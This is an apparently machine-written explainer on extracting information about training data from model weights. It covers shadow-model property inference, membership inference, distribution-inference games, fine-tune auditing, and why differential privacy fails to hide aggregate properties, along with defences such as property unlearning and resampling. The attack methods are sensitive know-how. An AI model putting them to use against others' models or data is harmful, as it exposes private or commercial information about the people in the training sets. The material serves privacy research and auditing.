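# Inferring training data properties and fine-tuning content from model weights

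## How training leaves traces in a network's weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The data therefore shapes the weights, and anyone who has the finished weights can try to work backwards from them to the data. Researchers have studied this under several names. Some see it as a privacy leak, and others want to find out what went into a model whose developer published the weights but not the training data.

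Before today's language models, Ateniese, Felici and colleagues argued in *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013) that a company selling a trained speech recogniser also reveals facts about the recordings used to train it, such as whether most of the speakers were women or had an Indian accent.

### Gradient descent as a sum

Most of the weights in a modern network are in linear layers. A linear layer takes a list of numbers x (pixel values, say, or the network's internal representation of a word) and multiplies it by a matrix W, whose entries are the weights, to produce another list, y = Wx. Many layers also add a constant to each output, but this doesn't affect the explanation that follows. Between layers, the network applies a simple fixed function to each number, often one that replaces negative values with zero.

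The weights usually start out random. The training program runs an example through the network and computes a loss L, a single number that grows as the output gets worse. It then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its gradient and goes on to the next examples:

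$$W \leftarrow W - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Plain gradient descent changes the weights only through these steps, so the final weights equal the initial weights plus the sum of the steps, each of which comes from particular examples.

For a linear layer the steps have a simple form. The weight in row i and column j affects only the i-th output, in proportion to the j-th input, so its gradient is $(\partial L/\partial y_i)\,x_j$. Write e for the error signal $-\eta\,\partial L/\partial y$. The step then adds $e_i x_j$ to that weight, and the whole table of such products is the outer product of e and x, written $e x^\top$. With x = (1, 0, 2) and e = (0.1, −0.2), the step adds the row (0.1, 0, 0.2) and the row (−0.2, 0, −0.4). Both rows are multiples of the input, which is why someone who sees the gradient from a single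 example can often recover the input. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, write the complete training run as

$$W = W_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t x_t^\top$$

where T counts every example each time the program uses it. They trace the mathematics to work from 1964 on the perceptron, an early single-layer network. Note that $x_t$ is the input to this particular layer. Only in the first layer is that the raw data.

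The formula also shows how training examples affect new outputs. For a new input x, the layer returns $W_0 x$ plus the sum of the old error signals, each multiplied by the overlap (dot product) between its old input and x. If x has no overlap with any training input, the layer returns $W_0 x$, as it would have before training. Irie and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles while logging every input to the layer, then gave it a sentence about a warship. The training passages with the largest overlap also came from articles about warships.

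But they needed the log to do this, and a finished weight matrix holds only the total. In one of their image classifiers, 3,000 training steps of 128 images each produced 384,000 outer products, all added into a middle layer of 800 by 800, or 640,000 weights. Storing the separate inputs and error signals for that layer would take about 614 million numbers. Many different datasets would give the same total, and Irie and colleagues describe the result as lossy compression. In general, algebra alone can't recover the separate terms from the sum, so the methods for reading data out of weights all use additional information, such as knowledge of what plausible data looks like or other models to compare with.

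Each error signal depends on the weights at that moment, and therefore on every earlier example, so the same photograph leaves a different trace early in training than it does late. The formula is exact for plain gradient descent, which Irie and colleagues used for their image classifiers. But developers of language models mostly use optimisers such as Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to its past gradients. Those steps still come from the data, but they are no longer exact outer products.

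To estimate how much information weights can hold, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained language models of 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their capacity on random data (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025). Random data has no patterns to generalise from, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which would come to some 675 megabytes for the largest size. This figure depends a good deal on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same approach with random labels and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues also found that memorisation of particular examples falls once the dataset outgrows the model's capacity and the model starts to generalise. This makes it harder to recover a single record from a huge dataset. It matters much less for an aggregate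 fact such as the share of women in the data, because that fact takes only a few bits to state and thousands of examples may have contributed to its trace in the weights.

### Weight deltas, LoRA and the singular value decomposition

Many models in circulation are fine-tunes, which developers make by training an existing base model further on a smaller dataset. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights gives the weight delta, ΔW. In the sum above, this subtraction cancels the random start and every step of the original training, leaving only the fine-tuning steps. An investigator who knows which base model was used and has access to its weights can therefore examine the trace of perhaps a few thousand examples instead of the whole pretraining corpus.

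Many fine-tunes come with the delta already separated. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheap way to fine-tune that relies on the rank of a matrix, the number of independent directions in which it acts. An outer product has rank 1, since whatever goes in, a multiple of the same vector e comes out. A sum of eight outer products has rank 8 at most, while a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have rank up to 4,096. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the change a model needs for a new task has low rank. They froze the original matrix and trained two thin matrices beside it:

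$$y = W_0 x + BAx$$

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix adapted at rank 8. B is then 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Together they have 65,536 parameters, 1/256 of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. On GPT-3, using rank 4 and adapting only two kinds of attention matrix shrank the file that stores a fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

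The product BA is the weight delta, although many different pairs B and A have the same product. By the same calculus, each step of plain gradient descent adds to A an outer product whose second factor is the layer's input x, so training still leaves traces of the input. An adapter can hold less of this information than the full matrix, though. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per adapter parameter on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, using random text, and treats the figure as a lower bound. At that rate, the adapter for the single matrix above would hold about 16 kilobytes.

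The standard tool for looking inside a delta is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces in order of size:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

The v's are input directions at right angles to one another, and the u's are output directions at right angles to one another. An input along $v_1$ comes out along $u_1$, scaled by the singular value $\sigma_1$. A rank-8 adapter has at most eight such pieces. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, compute them from B and A through an r by r matrix (8 by 8 here), without writing out the 16.8 million entries of the product. The pieces are usually not individual training examples, although the formula resembles the training sum. Thousands of examples have blended into eight pieces, and a piece with a large σ is more likely to reflect something many of them share, such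 as a topic or a format.

### Why raw weights are awkward data

Training an ordinary classifier to predict a fact about a network's training data from its list of weights runs into a problem, even when the networks have only two hidden neurons. Suppose a network takes one number as input. The first hidden neuron multiplies it by 2, the second multiplies it by −1, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is 3 times the first neuron's result plus 5 times the second's. The list of weights is (2, −1, 3, 5). An input of 1 gives 6, and an input of −2 gives 10.

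Writing the second neuron first changes the list to (−1, 2, 5, 3). Every entry is different, but the network still returns 6 and 10, and its outputs for all other inputs are also unchanged. Comparing the two lists entry by entry therefore makes little sense. For example, averaging them gives (0.5, 0.5, 4, 4), which defines a different function that returns 4 instead of 6 for an input of 1.

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, credit the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen (1990) and state it for a two-layer network $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where σ is now the fixed function between the layers. For any matrix P that reorders the neurons, replacing $W_1$ with $P^\top W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 P$ leaves the network's function unchanged. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count $10^{3498}$ orderings for a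 three-layer network with 512 neurons per layer, and note that only the random seed determines which one a training run reaches. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, list other such symmetries, including rescalings that a later normalisation step cancels.

One remedy is to reorder the neurons of one model to match another before comparing them. The fastest algorithm of Ainsworth and colleagues generally does this in seconds to a few minutes. Navon and colleagues designed networks that take weights as input and respect the reordering symmetry by construction. In their tests, these networks outperformed both alignment and training on randomly reordered copies. Fine-tunes of a single base model largely avoid the problem because they all start from the same neuron order, and a short fine-tune is unlikely to change it.

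### Shadow models

There is no formula that takes in weights and returns "60% women". The usual substitute is to manufacture models for which the answer is known and to learn the relation from them. Ateniese and colleagues gave the general recipe:

1. Choose a property of the training set, for example that men and women appear in equal numbers.
2. Assemble many training sets, about half of them with the property and half without.
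3. Train a model on each set, and turn each model into a list of features, such as its weights.
4. Train a meta-classifier, a classifier whose input is the description of a model, to predict from the features whether the property held.
5. Apply the meta-classifier to the target model.

The models in step 3 are now called shadow models, a term from Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They used the recipe to decide whether a given record was in a training set, with the models' outputs as features instead of the weights. The investigator knows the correct labels because they built every shadow training set.

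The recipe requires a separate training run for every labelled example, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, notes that accuracy can rise with the number of shadow models. The recipe also works only to the extent that the shadow models resemble the target. Ateniese and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and has complete access to the trained model. Their test was also fairly easy, because it used yes-or-no properties and strongly biased training sets, and they conceded that nobody was likely to sell classifiers trained on such data. Almost nobody has the resources to train hundreds of large language models from scratch as shadow models, but training hundreds of small LoRA adapters is feasible.

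### Who asks what

The questions that people put to weights differ a lot in how much they demand.

| Question | Example | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| An aggregate property | Were most of the speakers women? | Property inference |
| One record's membership | Was this patient's file in the training set? | Membership inference |
| A whole example | What did one of the training photographs look like? | Reconstruction |
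| A fine-tune's content | What did the developer teach the base model? | Fine-tune auditing |
| Ancestry | Which published model did this one start from? | Model lineage |
| A planted trigger | Does a secret phrase switch on hidden behaviour? | Trojan (backdoor) detection |

A privacy attacker mostly cares about membership and reconstruction. Membership alone can expose private information. In an example from Shokri and colleagues, a model is trained on the records of patients with a certain disease, so learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals that the person has the disease. They do not address what a model reveals about people in general, because a real correlation between a visible trait and an illness also holds for people whose data nobody used, and the model's builder cannot protect them by choosing a different training sample. For aggregate properties, Ateniese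 and colleagues had in mind a competitor seeking trade secrets, and they said explicitly that privacy was not their concern.

Rights holders, such as photographers or companies that release models under a licence, want to know whether a model was trained on a particular work or secretly derived from their own model. Auditors want to know what fine-tuning added and whether anyone planted a trigger. The techniques overlap heavily, so improvements to audit tools can also improve attacks.

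### White-box and black-box access

The methods an investigator can use depend on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to choose inputs and see the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the intermediate values, the gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues argue that this extra access matters most for failures that ordinary tests miss, such as backdoors, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

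They class access to the training data separately, as "outside-the-box" access, together with access to source code and documentation. Their table of techniques lists data evaluation as possible with that access alone. If the developer lets an auditor read the dataset, the auditor has little need to infer its contents. Reading weights is an attempt to get part of that information without the developer's cooperation, or to check what the developer has said.

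Casper and colleagues also describe de facto white-box access, in which an auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. A meta-classifier would suit this arrangement well, since it could run on the developer's machines and return only its prediction. As of January 2024, however, the publicly known voluntary external audits of leading proprietary systems had relied mainly on black-box access.

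## Property inference: classifiers that read other networks' parameters

The simplest white-box form of property inference applies the shadow-model recipe directly to a network's list of weights. Parisot, Pejó and Spagnuelo (2021), in *Property Inference Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran this version on a laptop:

1. They chose a property. The target model takes a photograph of a face and predicts whether the mouth is open. The attacker wants to know whether men made up at least 70% of the training images, which has nothing to do with the target's task.
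2. They drew 1,800 training sets of 2,000 images each from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Half the sets had a share of men somewhere above 70%, and half somewhere below.
3. They trained a shadow model on each set, using the target's architecture and requiring at least 85% accuracy on the mouth task.
4. They wrote out each shadow model's weights as one long list, its feature vector.
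5. They trained the meta-classifier, a small network with ten hidden neurons, to predict from the list whether the share of men was above 70%. This took 1,500 of the shadow models, plus 100 for tuning.
6. They applied the meta-classifier to the remaining 200 models, which stood in for targets.

Across nine architectures, Parisot and colleagues' meta-classifiers were between 56% and 80% accurate, mostly below 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. They judged the real privacy threat from this version of the attack to be low. The test was hard in one respect, because training sets with 69% and 71% men had opposite labels. They had expected larger networks to leak more, but found no significant correlation between parameter count and attack accuracy.

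### The first attacks: speech and network traffic

Ateniese and colleagues introduced the recipe in 2013 and tried it on simpler kinds of model. Their speech recogniser was a hidden Markov model, which represents each phoneme (a unit of speech sound) as a short chain of states and stores the range of sounds each state tends to produce. They used 11,137 recordings from VoxForge, an open collection that labels speakers' accents, to train some recognisers only on speakers of Indian English and others on speakers with different accents. The meta-classifier received one row of data for each phoneme, consisting of 25 means and 25 variances.

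The meta-classifier, a decision tree, classified 922 of 1,016 test rows correctly. Ateniese and colleagues then measured which phonemes differed most between the Indian-English recogniser and the others, and trained a new tree on only the top five. The new tree classified 306 of 314 rows correctly and had 21 nodes, compared with more than 811 in the first. Most of the information that identified the accent was apparently in a few phonemes.

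The network-traffic experiment used 70 support vector machines trained to distinguish web traffic from DNS traffic, the lookups that turn website names into addresses. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes and stores the training examples closest to it, called support vectors. In half of the training sets, all the web traffic went to Google's search engine, and in the other half none did. The data left out the computers' addresses, but the meta-classifier still labelled 5,098 of 5,291 support vectors correctly, or 96%.

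These scores are less impressive than they look. They measure accuracy on individual phonemes and support vectors rather than on whole models. A support vector is also a training example, so anyone who obtains the traffic classifier already has part of its training data. The cross-validation also seems to have split the data by support vector rather than by classifier, in which case vectors from one classifier could end up in both the training and test data.

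### Dealing with neuron order

In the speech attack, the row for a given phoneme describes the same sound in every recogniser. Neurons in a neural network have no such labels, and their order is arbitrary. The survey *Inference Attacks* (2024) gives this as one reason the 2013 method did poorly on neural networks. The other is their large number of parameters, which makes the shadow models and the meta-classifier harder to train.

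Ganju, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2018) proposed two remedies in *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations*. One is to sort every model's neurons into a standard order before listing the parameters. The earlier network with two hidden neurons can be listed as (2, −1, 3, 5) or (−1, 2, 5, 3), but putting the neuron with the larger incoming weight first turns both lists into (2, −1, 3, 5). With any sorting rule, however, a tiny difference between training runs can swap two neurons whose values are almost equal.

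The other remedy is to treat each layer as a set, which has no order to begin with. It uses DeepSets, a general architecture for data that comes in sets. In simplified form, the meta-classifier computes

$$L_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \phi_i(w_{ij}, b_{ij}), \qquad \text{prediction} = \rho(L_1, \dots, L_k)$$

$w_{ij}$ is the row of incoming weights of neuron j in layer i, $b_{ij}$ is the constant that the neuron adds, and $n_i$ is the number of neurons in the layer. The function $\phi_i$ is a small neural network that turns the description of one neuron into a short list of numbers. The meta-classifier applies $\phi_i$ to every neuron in the layer and adds up the results to get $L_i$. Another small network, ρ, takes the totals for all k layers and outputs a probability for each property. Training adjusts the weights of ρ and every $\phi_i$ together. If $\phi_i$ learned to return 1 for neurons with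 a certain pattern of weights and 0 for the rest, $L_i$ would be the number of neurons with that pattern.

A sum is the same in any order, so for the two-neuron network the first layer gives φ₁(2) + φ₁(−1) whichever order the hidden neurons are in. But the formula solves only part of the problem, because swapping the hidden neurons also changes the output neuron's incoming weights from (3, 5) to (5, 3), and φ₂ can return different values for these. The full architecture also uses features from earlier layers, which the formula leaves out. The later designs of Navon and colleagues account for rows and columns together.

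Using one φ for a whole layer also makes the meta-classifier much smaller. In *Lessons Learned*, Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues (2022) attacked a handwritten-digit classifier with 101,770 parameters, most of them in a layer of 128 neurons with 784 inputs each. If the meta-classifier took all of these parameters as input, ten neurons in its first layer would need over a million weights. Ten neurons inside φ₁ need only 7,850, because φ₁ handles one neuron's 784 weights and one constant at a time. Each shadow model also gives φ₁ 128 examples to learn from.

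Ganju's master's thesis, *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (2018), compared sorted lists, graphs and sets on synthetic data, US census records and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. All three increased the leakage, and sets worked best. According to *Inference Attacks*, Ganju and colleagues' approach raised the baseline's lowest accuracy by 30 percentage points and its highest by 27.

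Ganju and colleagues also inferred properties that an attacker might want to know. They inferred from a smile classifier how attractive the people in its training photographs were. Another classifier detected Bitcoin mining from a computer's performance counters, and they could tell from its weights whether the training logs came from machines patched against Meltdown and Spectre, two processor vulnerabilities. An intruder could use that to judge which attacks are still likely to work.

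Stock and colleagues used the set-based attack on three kinds of target, with 2,000 shadow models for each property in a pair. Their results look far better than those from flattened weights, but the tasks and properties differ too much for a direct comparison.

| Attack | Target's task | What the meta-classifier had to distinguish | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened weights (Parisot and colleagues) | Open or closed mouth | More or less than 70% men | 56–80% |
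| Sets (Stock and colleagues) | Handwritten digits | Clean or noisy images | 100% |
| Sets (Stock and colleagues) | Income from census data | Half men or two-thirds men | 99.3% |
| Sets (Stock and colleagues) | Gender from a face | Only white people or none | 99.8% |

An outsider should not expect to reach 99%, because Stock and colleagues wanted a strong attack to defend against, and they note that a model's owner can build the meta-classifier from the real training data. They also describe training all the shadow models for each property on a single auxiliary dataset, and the test targets in the same way. A meta-classifier could then succeed by telling the two properties' datasets apart, even if it had learned nothing general about the share of men.

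### Convolutional networks and stricter tests

The set-based design originally worked only on fully connected layers, in which every neuron has a weight for every input. Most image classifiers also have convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional block, with dimensions for filter height, filter width, input channels and output channels. The order of the output channels is arbitrary, like the order of neurons in a fully connected layer. But positions within a filter matter, because moving a weight from the top left corner to the centre changes what the filter detects.

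In *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, Suri and Evans (2021) therefore flatten every dimension of a convolutional layer's weights except the output channels. For example, six 5-by-5 filters over a three-channel colour image become six lists of 75 numbers, all in the same order. The meta-classifier treats each list like the incoming weights of one neuron, applying φ to each list and summing the six results. Suri and Evans used this method to attack networks with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, which they had trained from scratch on CelebA.

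Suri and Evans also used stricter experimental controls. The attacker and target drew on separate pools of data, every training set was a fresh random sample, and sets with and without the property were the same size. Otherwise, a meta-classifier may pick up some other difference between the datasets. They reproduced the accuracies reported in earlier papers when they used those papers' designs, but accuracy dropped significantly under their own. On census data, even their best attack reached an average accuracy of 75% only when the shares of women in the two training sets differed by 50 percentage points, such as 20% and 70%. The same was true for smile detection on CelebA.

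Hand X-rays were an exception. The target model estimated a child's age from the bones, and a difference of 0.2 in the share of girls was enough. So the risk depends a good deal on the data. However, this model used a ready-made network to extract features, and training set only the weights of two layers on top.

An attacker may not need all the layers. Suri and Evans found that one or a few layers contain most of the information about the training data property. Parisot and colleagues tested the convolutional and fully connected weights separately. They found that for most architectures, attacks using only the fully connected weights did as well as attacks using the whole network, and sometimes better.

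The approach changed little in the following years. *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* (Tian, 2023) reports that, as of 2023, all the white-box attacks still used meta-classifiers on order-independent representations of the weights. Berthold's 2025 thesis, *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks*, again deals with fully connected networks, but in a multi-class setting. Adding classes is simple in principle. For k properties, the attacker trains k groups of shadow models and gives the meta-classifier k outputs.

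### What the attacker needs

Training the shadow models takes more computation than any other part of the attack. Ganju and colleagues used 800 for each of the two candidate distributions, as did Suri and Evans. On a 14-core processor, Stock and colleagues needed about 8 seconds to train one of their small fully connected networks and about 5 minutes for a convolutional one. Training the 4,000 convolutional shadow models one after another would take about two weeks. If the shadow training sets are as large as the target's, the attack takes hundreds or thousands of times as much computation as training the target did. In Suri and Evans's experiments, black-box tests that needed less computation often did as well.

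The attacker also needs to know a lot about the target. Shadow models must have the same architecture, which is usually public if the target's weights are published. Stock and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the batch size, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data too. Obtaining suitable data is harder, because the attacker must assemble many training sets that resemble the target's in everything except the property. An auditor who has no idea what the training data looked like can't do this.

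The attacker also has to think of the property in advance. A meta-classifier that infers the share of men in the training data gives no information about age, and inferring age requires new training sets and new shadow models. Ateniese and colleagues suggested trying one property after another, which requires another round of training for each.

### Defences

Differential privacy, the usual defence against other privacy attacks, only slightly reduces the success of property inference, so researchers have looked for more specific defences. Ganju and colleagues proposed rescaling neurons. In a network that replaces negative values with zero between layers, the owner can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and constant by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's outputs. In the two-neuron network, the first neuron's incoming weight would go from 2 to 20 and its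 outgoing weight from 3 to 0.3. This changes the meta-classifier's inputs, but Stock and colleagues point out that it works only in networks that use this function or a close variant between layers. Suri and Evans note that it doesn't protect against black-box attacks, because the outputs stay the same. An attacker could also undo the rescaling by bringing every neuron to a standard scale.

Stock and colleagues developed a method called property unlearning. The owner first builds a meta-classifier and applies it to their own model. Suppose it gives a probability of 92% to one property and 8% to the other. The owner then adjusts the model's weights by gradient descent until the meta-classifier gives 50% to each. If a step doesn't bring the output closer to 50%, the program discards it and tries again with half the step size. In all three experiments this worked against the owner's meta-classifier,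 and the models lost only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points of accuracy on their real task.

A real attacker, however, would use a different meta-classifier. To simulate this, Stock and colleagues trained 20 of them on digit models. They put 200 target models through unlearning against 15 of the meta-classifiers in turn, tested the results with the other five, and rotated the groups. After one round, the unseen meta-classifiers still identified the property in most targets. After about ten rounds their average output approached 50%, equivalent to guessing, but the average hid large differences between them. Even after all 15 rounds, some were still confidently right about most or all of the 200 models. Others had become confidently wrong, and an attacker who noticed this could reverse their answers.

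To find out why, Stock and colleagues used LIME, a tool that estimates how much each input contributes to a classifier's decision. They applied it to two meta-classifiers trained on the same shadow models and found that the two relied on clearly different weights of the same target. Many combinations of a network's roughly 100,000 weights seem to correlate with the property. To fool one meta-classifier, unlearning only has to disturb the combination it uses, much as a small change to a photograph can fool an image classifier without changing what the photograph shows. A meta-classifier that relies on other weights is largely unaffected.

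Another of their experiments also suggests that the trace is spread widely. They used t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a two-dimensional map, to plot 2,000 models by their weights without giving it any labels. Distance from the centre of the map alone identified the property 86.7% of the time for the digit models and 72% for the face models. The census models showed no such separation.

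The remaining option is to change the data before training. Parisot and colleagues suggest cropping the photographs to the mouth, since the task requires nothing else, but warn that gender may show in unexpected parts of a face. Stock and colleagues tested several other changes. Adding random noise to the images cut the attack's accuracy from 100% to 51% on digits and from 86.5% to 52% on faces, but it also lowered the face models' performance on their own task by 13 percentage points. Scattered black and white pixels, a sparser kind of noise, protected the face models almost as well and lowered their performance by 4.4 points.

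Census data was harder to protect. Replacing every entry in the gender column with the same value reduced the attack's accuracy from 91.5% to 63.5%, still better than guessing, presumably because other columns, such as family relationship, are correlated with gender. Training on artificial records generated from the real ones reduced it to 61.5%. In all these tests, the attacker had trained the shadow models on unaltered data. An attacker who knew about the defence could apply the same noise or generate similar artificial records for the shadow models. Stock and colleagues expect that this would weaken the protection, while the owner's model would still lose just as much accuracy.

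## Inferring the training distribution, and why differential privacy does not prevent it

An accuracy of 75% is unimpressive when the attacker only has to tell 20% women from 70%, and striking when the choice is between 50% and 55%. To make such results comparable, Suri and Evans restated property inference as a game between a trainer and an adversary, which they call distribution inference:

1. Both players know a general distribution, such as emails labelled as spam or not spam, and two altered versions of it. In one version 80% of the emails are negative in tone, and in the other 50%.
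2. The trainer picks one of the two versions at random and draws a training set from it.
3. The trainer trains a model on this set and hands it over.
4. The adversary, who has seen none of the training emails, guesses which version the trainer picked.

The adversary's advantage is the probability of answering "80%" when this is true minus the probability of answering "80%" when it is false. Random guessing has an advantage of 0, and an adversary who is right 70% of the time in both cases has an advantage of 0.4. The game requires the adversary to start with two candidate distributions. Suri and Evans acknowledge this limitation and also test attacks that estimate the share directly.

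### Counting leaked records

Their measure of leakage compares an attack on the model with an adversary who has no model but can draw records from the training distribution and check each for the property. The number of draws this adversary needs to match the attack's accuracy indicates how much the model leaked.

Suppose an attack can tell whether 50% or 60% of the records in a training distribution are women with 70% accuracy. Someone who instead saw n records drawn from that distribution would answer "60%" whenever more than about 55% of them were women. The share in the sample varies around the true share with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, so by the normal approximation this rule is right with probability Φ(0.1√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This matches the attack's 70% accuracy at n ≈ 27.

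Suri and Evans use a different formula, which gives much smaller numbers. For an attack with accuracy ω on shares α₀ and α₁, where α₀ is the smaller, they calculate

$$n_{\text{leaked}} = \frac{\log\left(4\omega(1-\omega)\right)}{\log r}, \qquad r = \max\left(\frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_1},\ \frac{1-\alpha_1}{1-\alpha_0}\right)$$

For the same example this gives about 1, although a single draw would allow only 55% accuracy. The formula is derived from an upper limit on the accuracy of any test with n draws, so it gives the minimum number of draws needed. This minimum is furthest below the true number when the shares are close together. For 50% against 52% at 95% accuracy, Suri and Evans's formula gives about 42 records, while the normal approximation gives about 6,800.

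For direct estimates, they divide α(1 − α) by the squared error. The result is the number of random draws for which the sample share would have the same expected squared error, so it is not a minimum. The table gives both measures, with the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

| Data and task | Property | Records leaked, two candidates | Records leaked, direct estimate | Typical error |
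|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, income | Share of women | 0.2 | 8.8 | 23 |
| Census, income | Share of white people | 0.1 | 6.0 | 30 |
| CelebA, smiling | Share of women | 0.3 | 10.6 | 17 |
| CelebA, gender | Share of young people | 0.2 | 5.1 | 22 |
| Hand X-rays, age | Share of girls | 6.2 | 269.4 | 3 |
| Citation network, subject area | Average links per paper | 30.6 | – | – |

The direct estimates look far more damaging, in large part because they are scored with a different formula. When Suri and Evans used the same estimators to choose between two candidates, the census figure for women was 0.3 instead of 8.8. Always guessing 50% would give a typical error of about 32 points on the census data, so the estimates for race are barely better than no attack. The X-ray models are again an exception, as are the citation models. Someone with the weights of an X-ray model could estimate the share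 of girls in its training data to within a few points.

A seventh experiment shows how much the separate data pools matter. Its models detected infected computers in network traffic, and the meta-classifier tried to infer how tightly the network was clustered. With a shared pool, the meta-classifier was nearly perfect after training on only ten models, but with separate pools its accuracy fell to about 51%.

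### Are the weights worth having?

The cheap black-box tests of Suri and Evans compare the model's accuracy on data from each candidate distribution. Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, developed a stronger one. The adversary trains 50 shadow models on each candidate distribution, gives the same inputs to all of them and to the target, and records the probabilities they assign to each class. For a shadow model N and the target M, the difference between their answers is the average over the inputs x of

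$$\sum_{c} N(x)_c \,\log \frac{N(x)_c}{M(x)_c}$$

where $N(x)_c$ is the probability that N gives to class c. This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree completely. The adversary then takes pairs of shadow models, one from each distribution, and checks which of the two is closer to the target. The pairs vote on the answer.

Suri and colleagues compared this attack with the set-based meta-classifier, which reads the weights, on twelve combinations of task and property. The black-box attack was more accurate in ten of the twelve at distinguishing a 50% share from a 20% share (or, for the citation network, an average of 13 links from 10). When the property was the share of women, its accuracy was 90% against the meta-classifier's 79% on the census data, and 90% against 58% on the smile data. It also needs less knowledge of the target. Five shadow models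 per distribution were often enough for substantial leakage, and the attack still worked when the target returned only labels, not probabilities.

Anyone who holds the weights can also run the model, so white-box access can't be worth less than black-box access. The result instead points to a weakness in the meta-classifiers, which Suri and colleagues attribute partly to the difficulty of finding a faint pattern among a very large number of parameters. The weights did reveal more in the two exceptions, where the models judged whether a mouth was open and the properties were wavy hair and high cheekbones. For wavy hair, which has almost no correlation with an open mouth, the meta-classifier reached 92% and the black-box attack 57%. A model has little reason to use such a property in its answers, which may be why the answers revealed so little. But this can't be the whole explanation, because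 high cheekbones had the strongest correlation with the task of any property tested on CelebA.

### What differential privacy guarantees

A differentially private training procedure uses random noise, so one dataset can lead to many different models, each with some probability. Call two datasets neighbours if they have the same size and differ in one record. A procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours X and X′ and every set R of possible models,

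$$\Pr[A(X) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(X') \in R]$$

Practical versions also allow a tiny extra probability δ. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. An adversary guessing which of two equally likely neighbouring datasets the model was trained on can then be right at most 73% of the time, even knowing every other record.

Moving a 10,000-record set from 40% women to 60% means replacing 2,000 records. The owner could make the change one record at a time, and each replacement may multiply the probabilities by another $e^{\varepsilon}$. For the whole change, the guarantee is only

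$$\Pr[A(X_{40}) \in R] \le e^{2000\,\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(X_{60}) \in R]$$

At ε = 1 the factor is a number with 869 digits. No probability exceeds 1 anyway, so this group bound constrains nothing. (Many papers define neighbours by adding or removing a record, which makes each replacement count as two steps and the bound weaker still.)

In theory, the owner could limit the adversary to 73% accuracy on the 2,000-record change by using a much smaller ε of 1/2,000. But then training on any two datasets, even two with no record in common, would have to produce any given model with probabilities within a factor of $e^5$ (about 148) of each other. The model could contain at most about 7 bits of information about its training data, which is too little for it to be useful.

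The owner can even publish the secret and still satisfy differential privacy. Releasing the number of women with Laplace noise of scale 1 added meets the definition with ε = 1, and the released count is off by only one on average. The definition allows this by design. As Suri and Evans point out, most differentially private methods aim to protect individual records while keeping aggregate statistics as accurate as possible.

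### What noise does in practice

Noise could still help without a guarantee, so Suri and colleagues tested it on census models. They used DP-SGD, a form of gradient descent that limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum. At ε = 1.0 and ε = 0.12, the KL attack became less accurate but still worked well for shares far from 50%.

Much of this protection disappeared when the adversary trained the shadow models with the same noise. Average accuracy was 86.4% at ε = 1.0 and 91.5% at ε = 0.12, compared with 82.5% for ordinary training. The average number of leaked records fell from 4.2 to 2.9 at the weaker privacy setting but rose to 4.8 at the stronger one. These results cover only one dataset and one property, but they do not support the idea that stronger privacy for individuals also hides aggregate properties. An adversary could plausibly copy the noise, because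 organisations that release differentially private models often publish their ε.

Other kinds of noise did little better. Flipping 20% of the training labels lowered the average leakage on census data, but leakage stayed high for extreme shares. Training on deliberately perturbed images made attacks on the face models more accurate at moderate strength. At the highest strength, the accuracy of the attack on the share of women fell to 59%, but the models were also worse at their own task. Across the experiments, more accurate models tended to leak more, so some of these defences may work only because the model learns less.

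Resampling the data was more effective. An owner with data on 7,000 women and 3,000 men can discard 4,000 of the women and train on equal numbers. Resampling reduced the attack's average accuracy to below 54% for women in CelebA, below 57% for women in the census data and about 60% on the X-rays. However, the owner has to know which property to hide, and loses training data. In the X-ray models, resampling also raised precision for some groups and lowered it for others, by as much as 20%.

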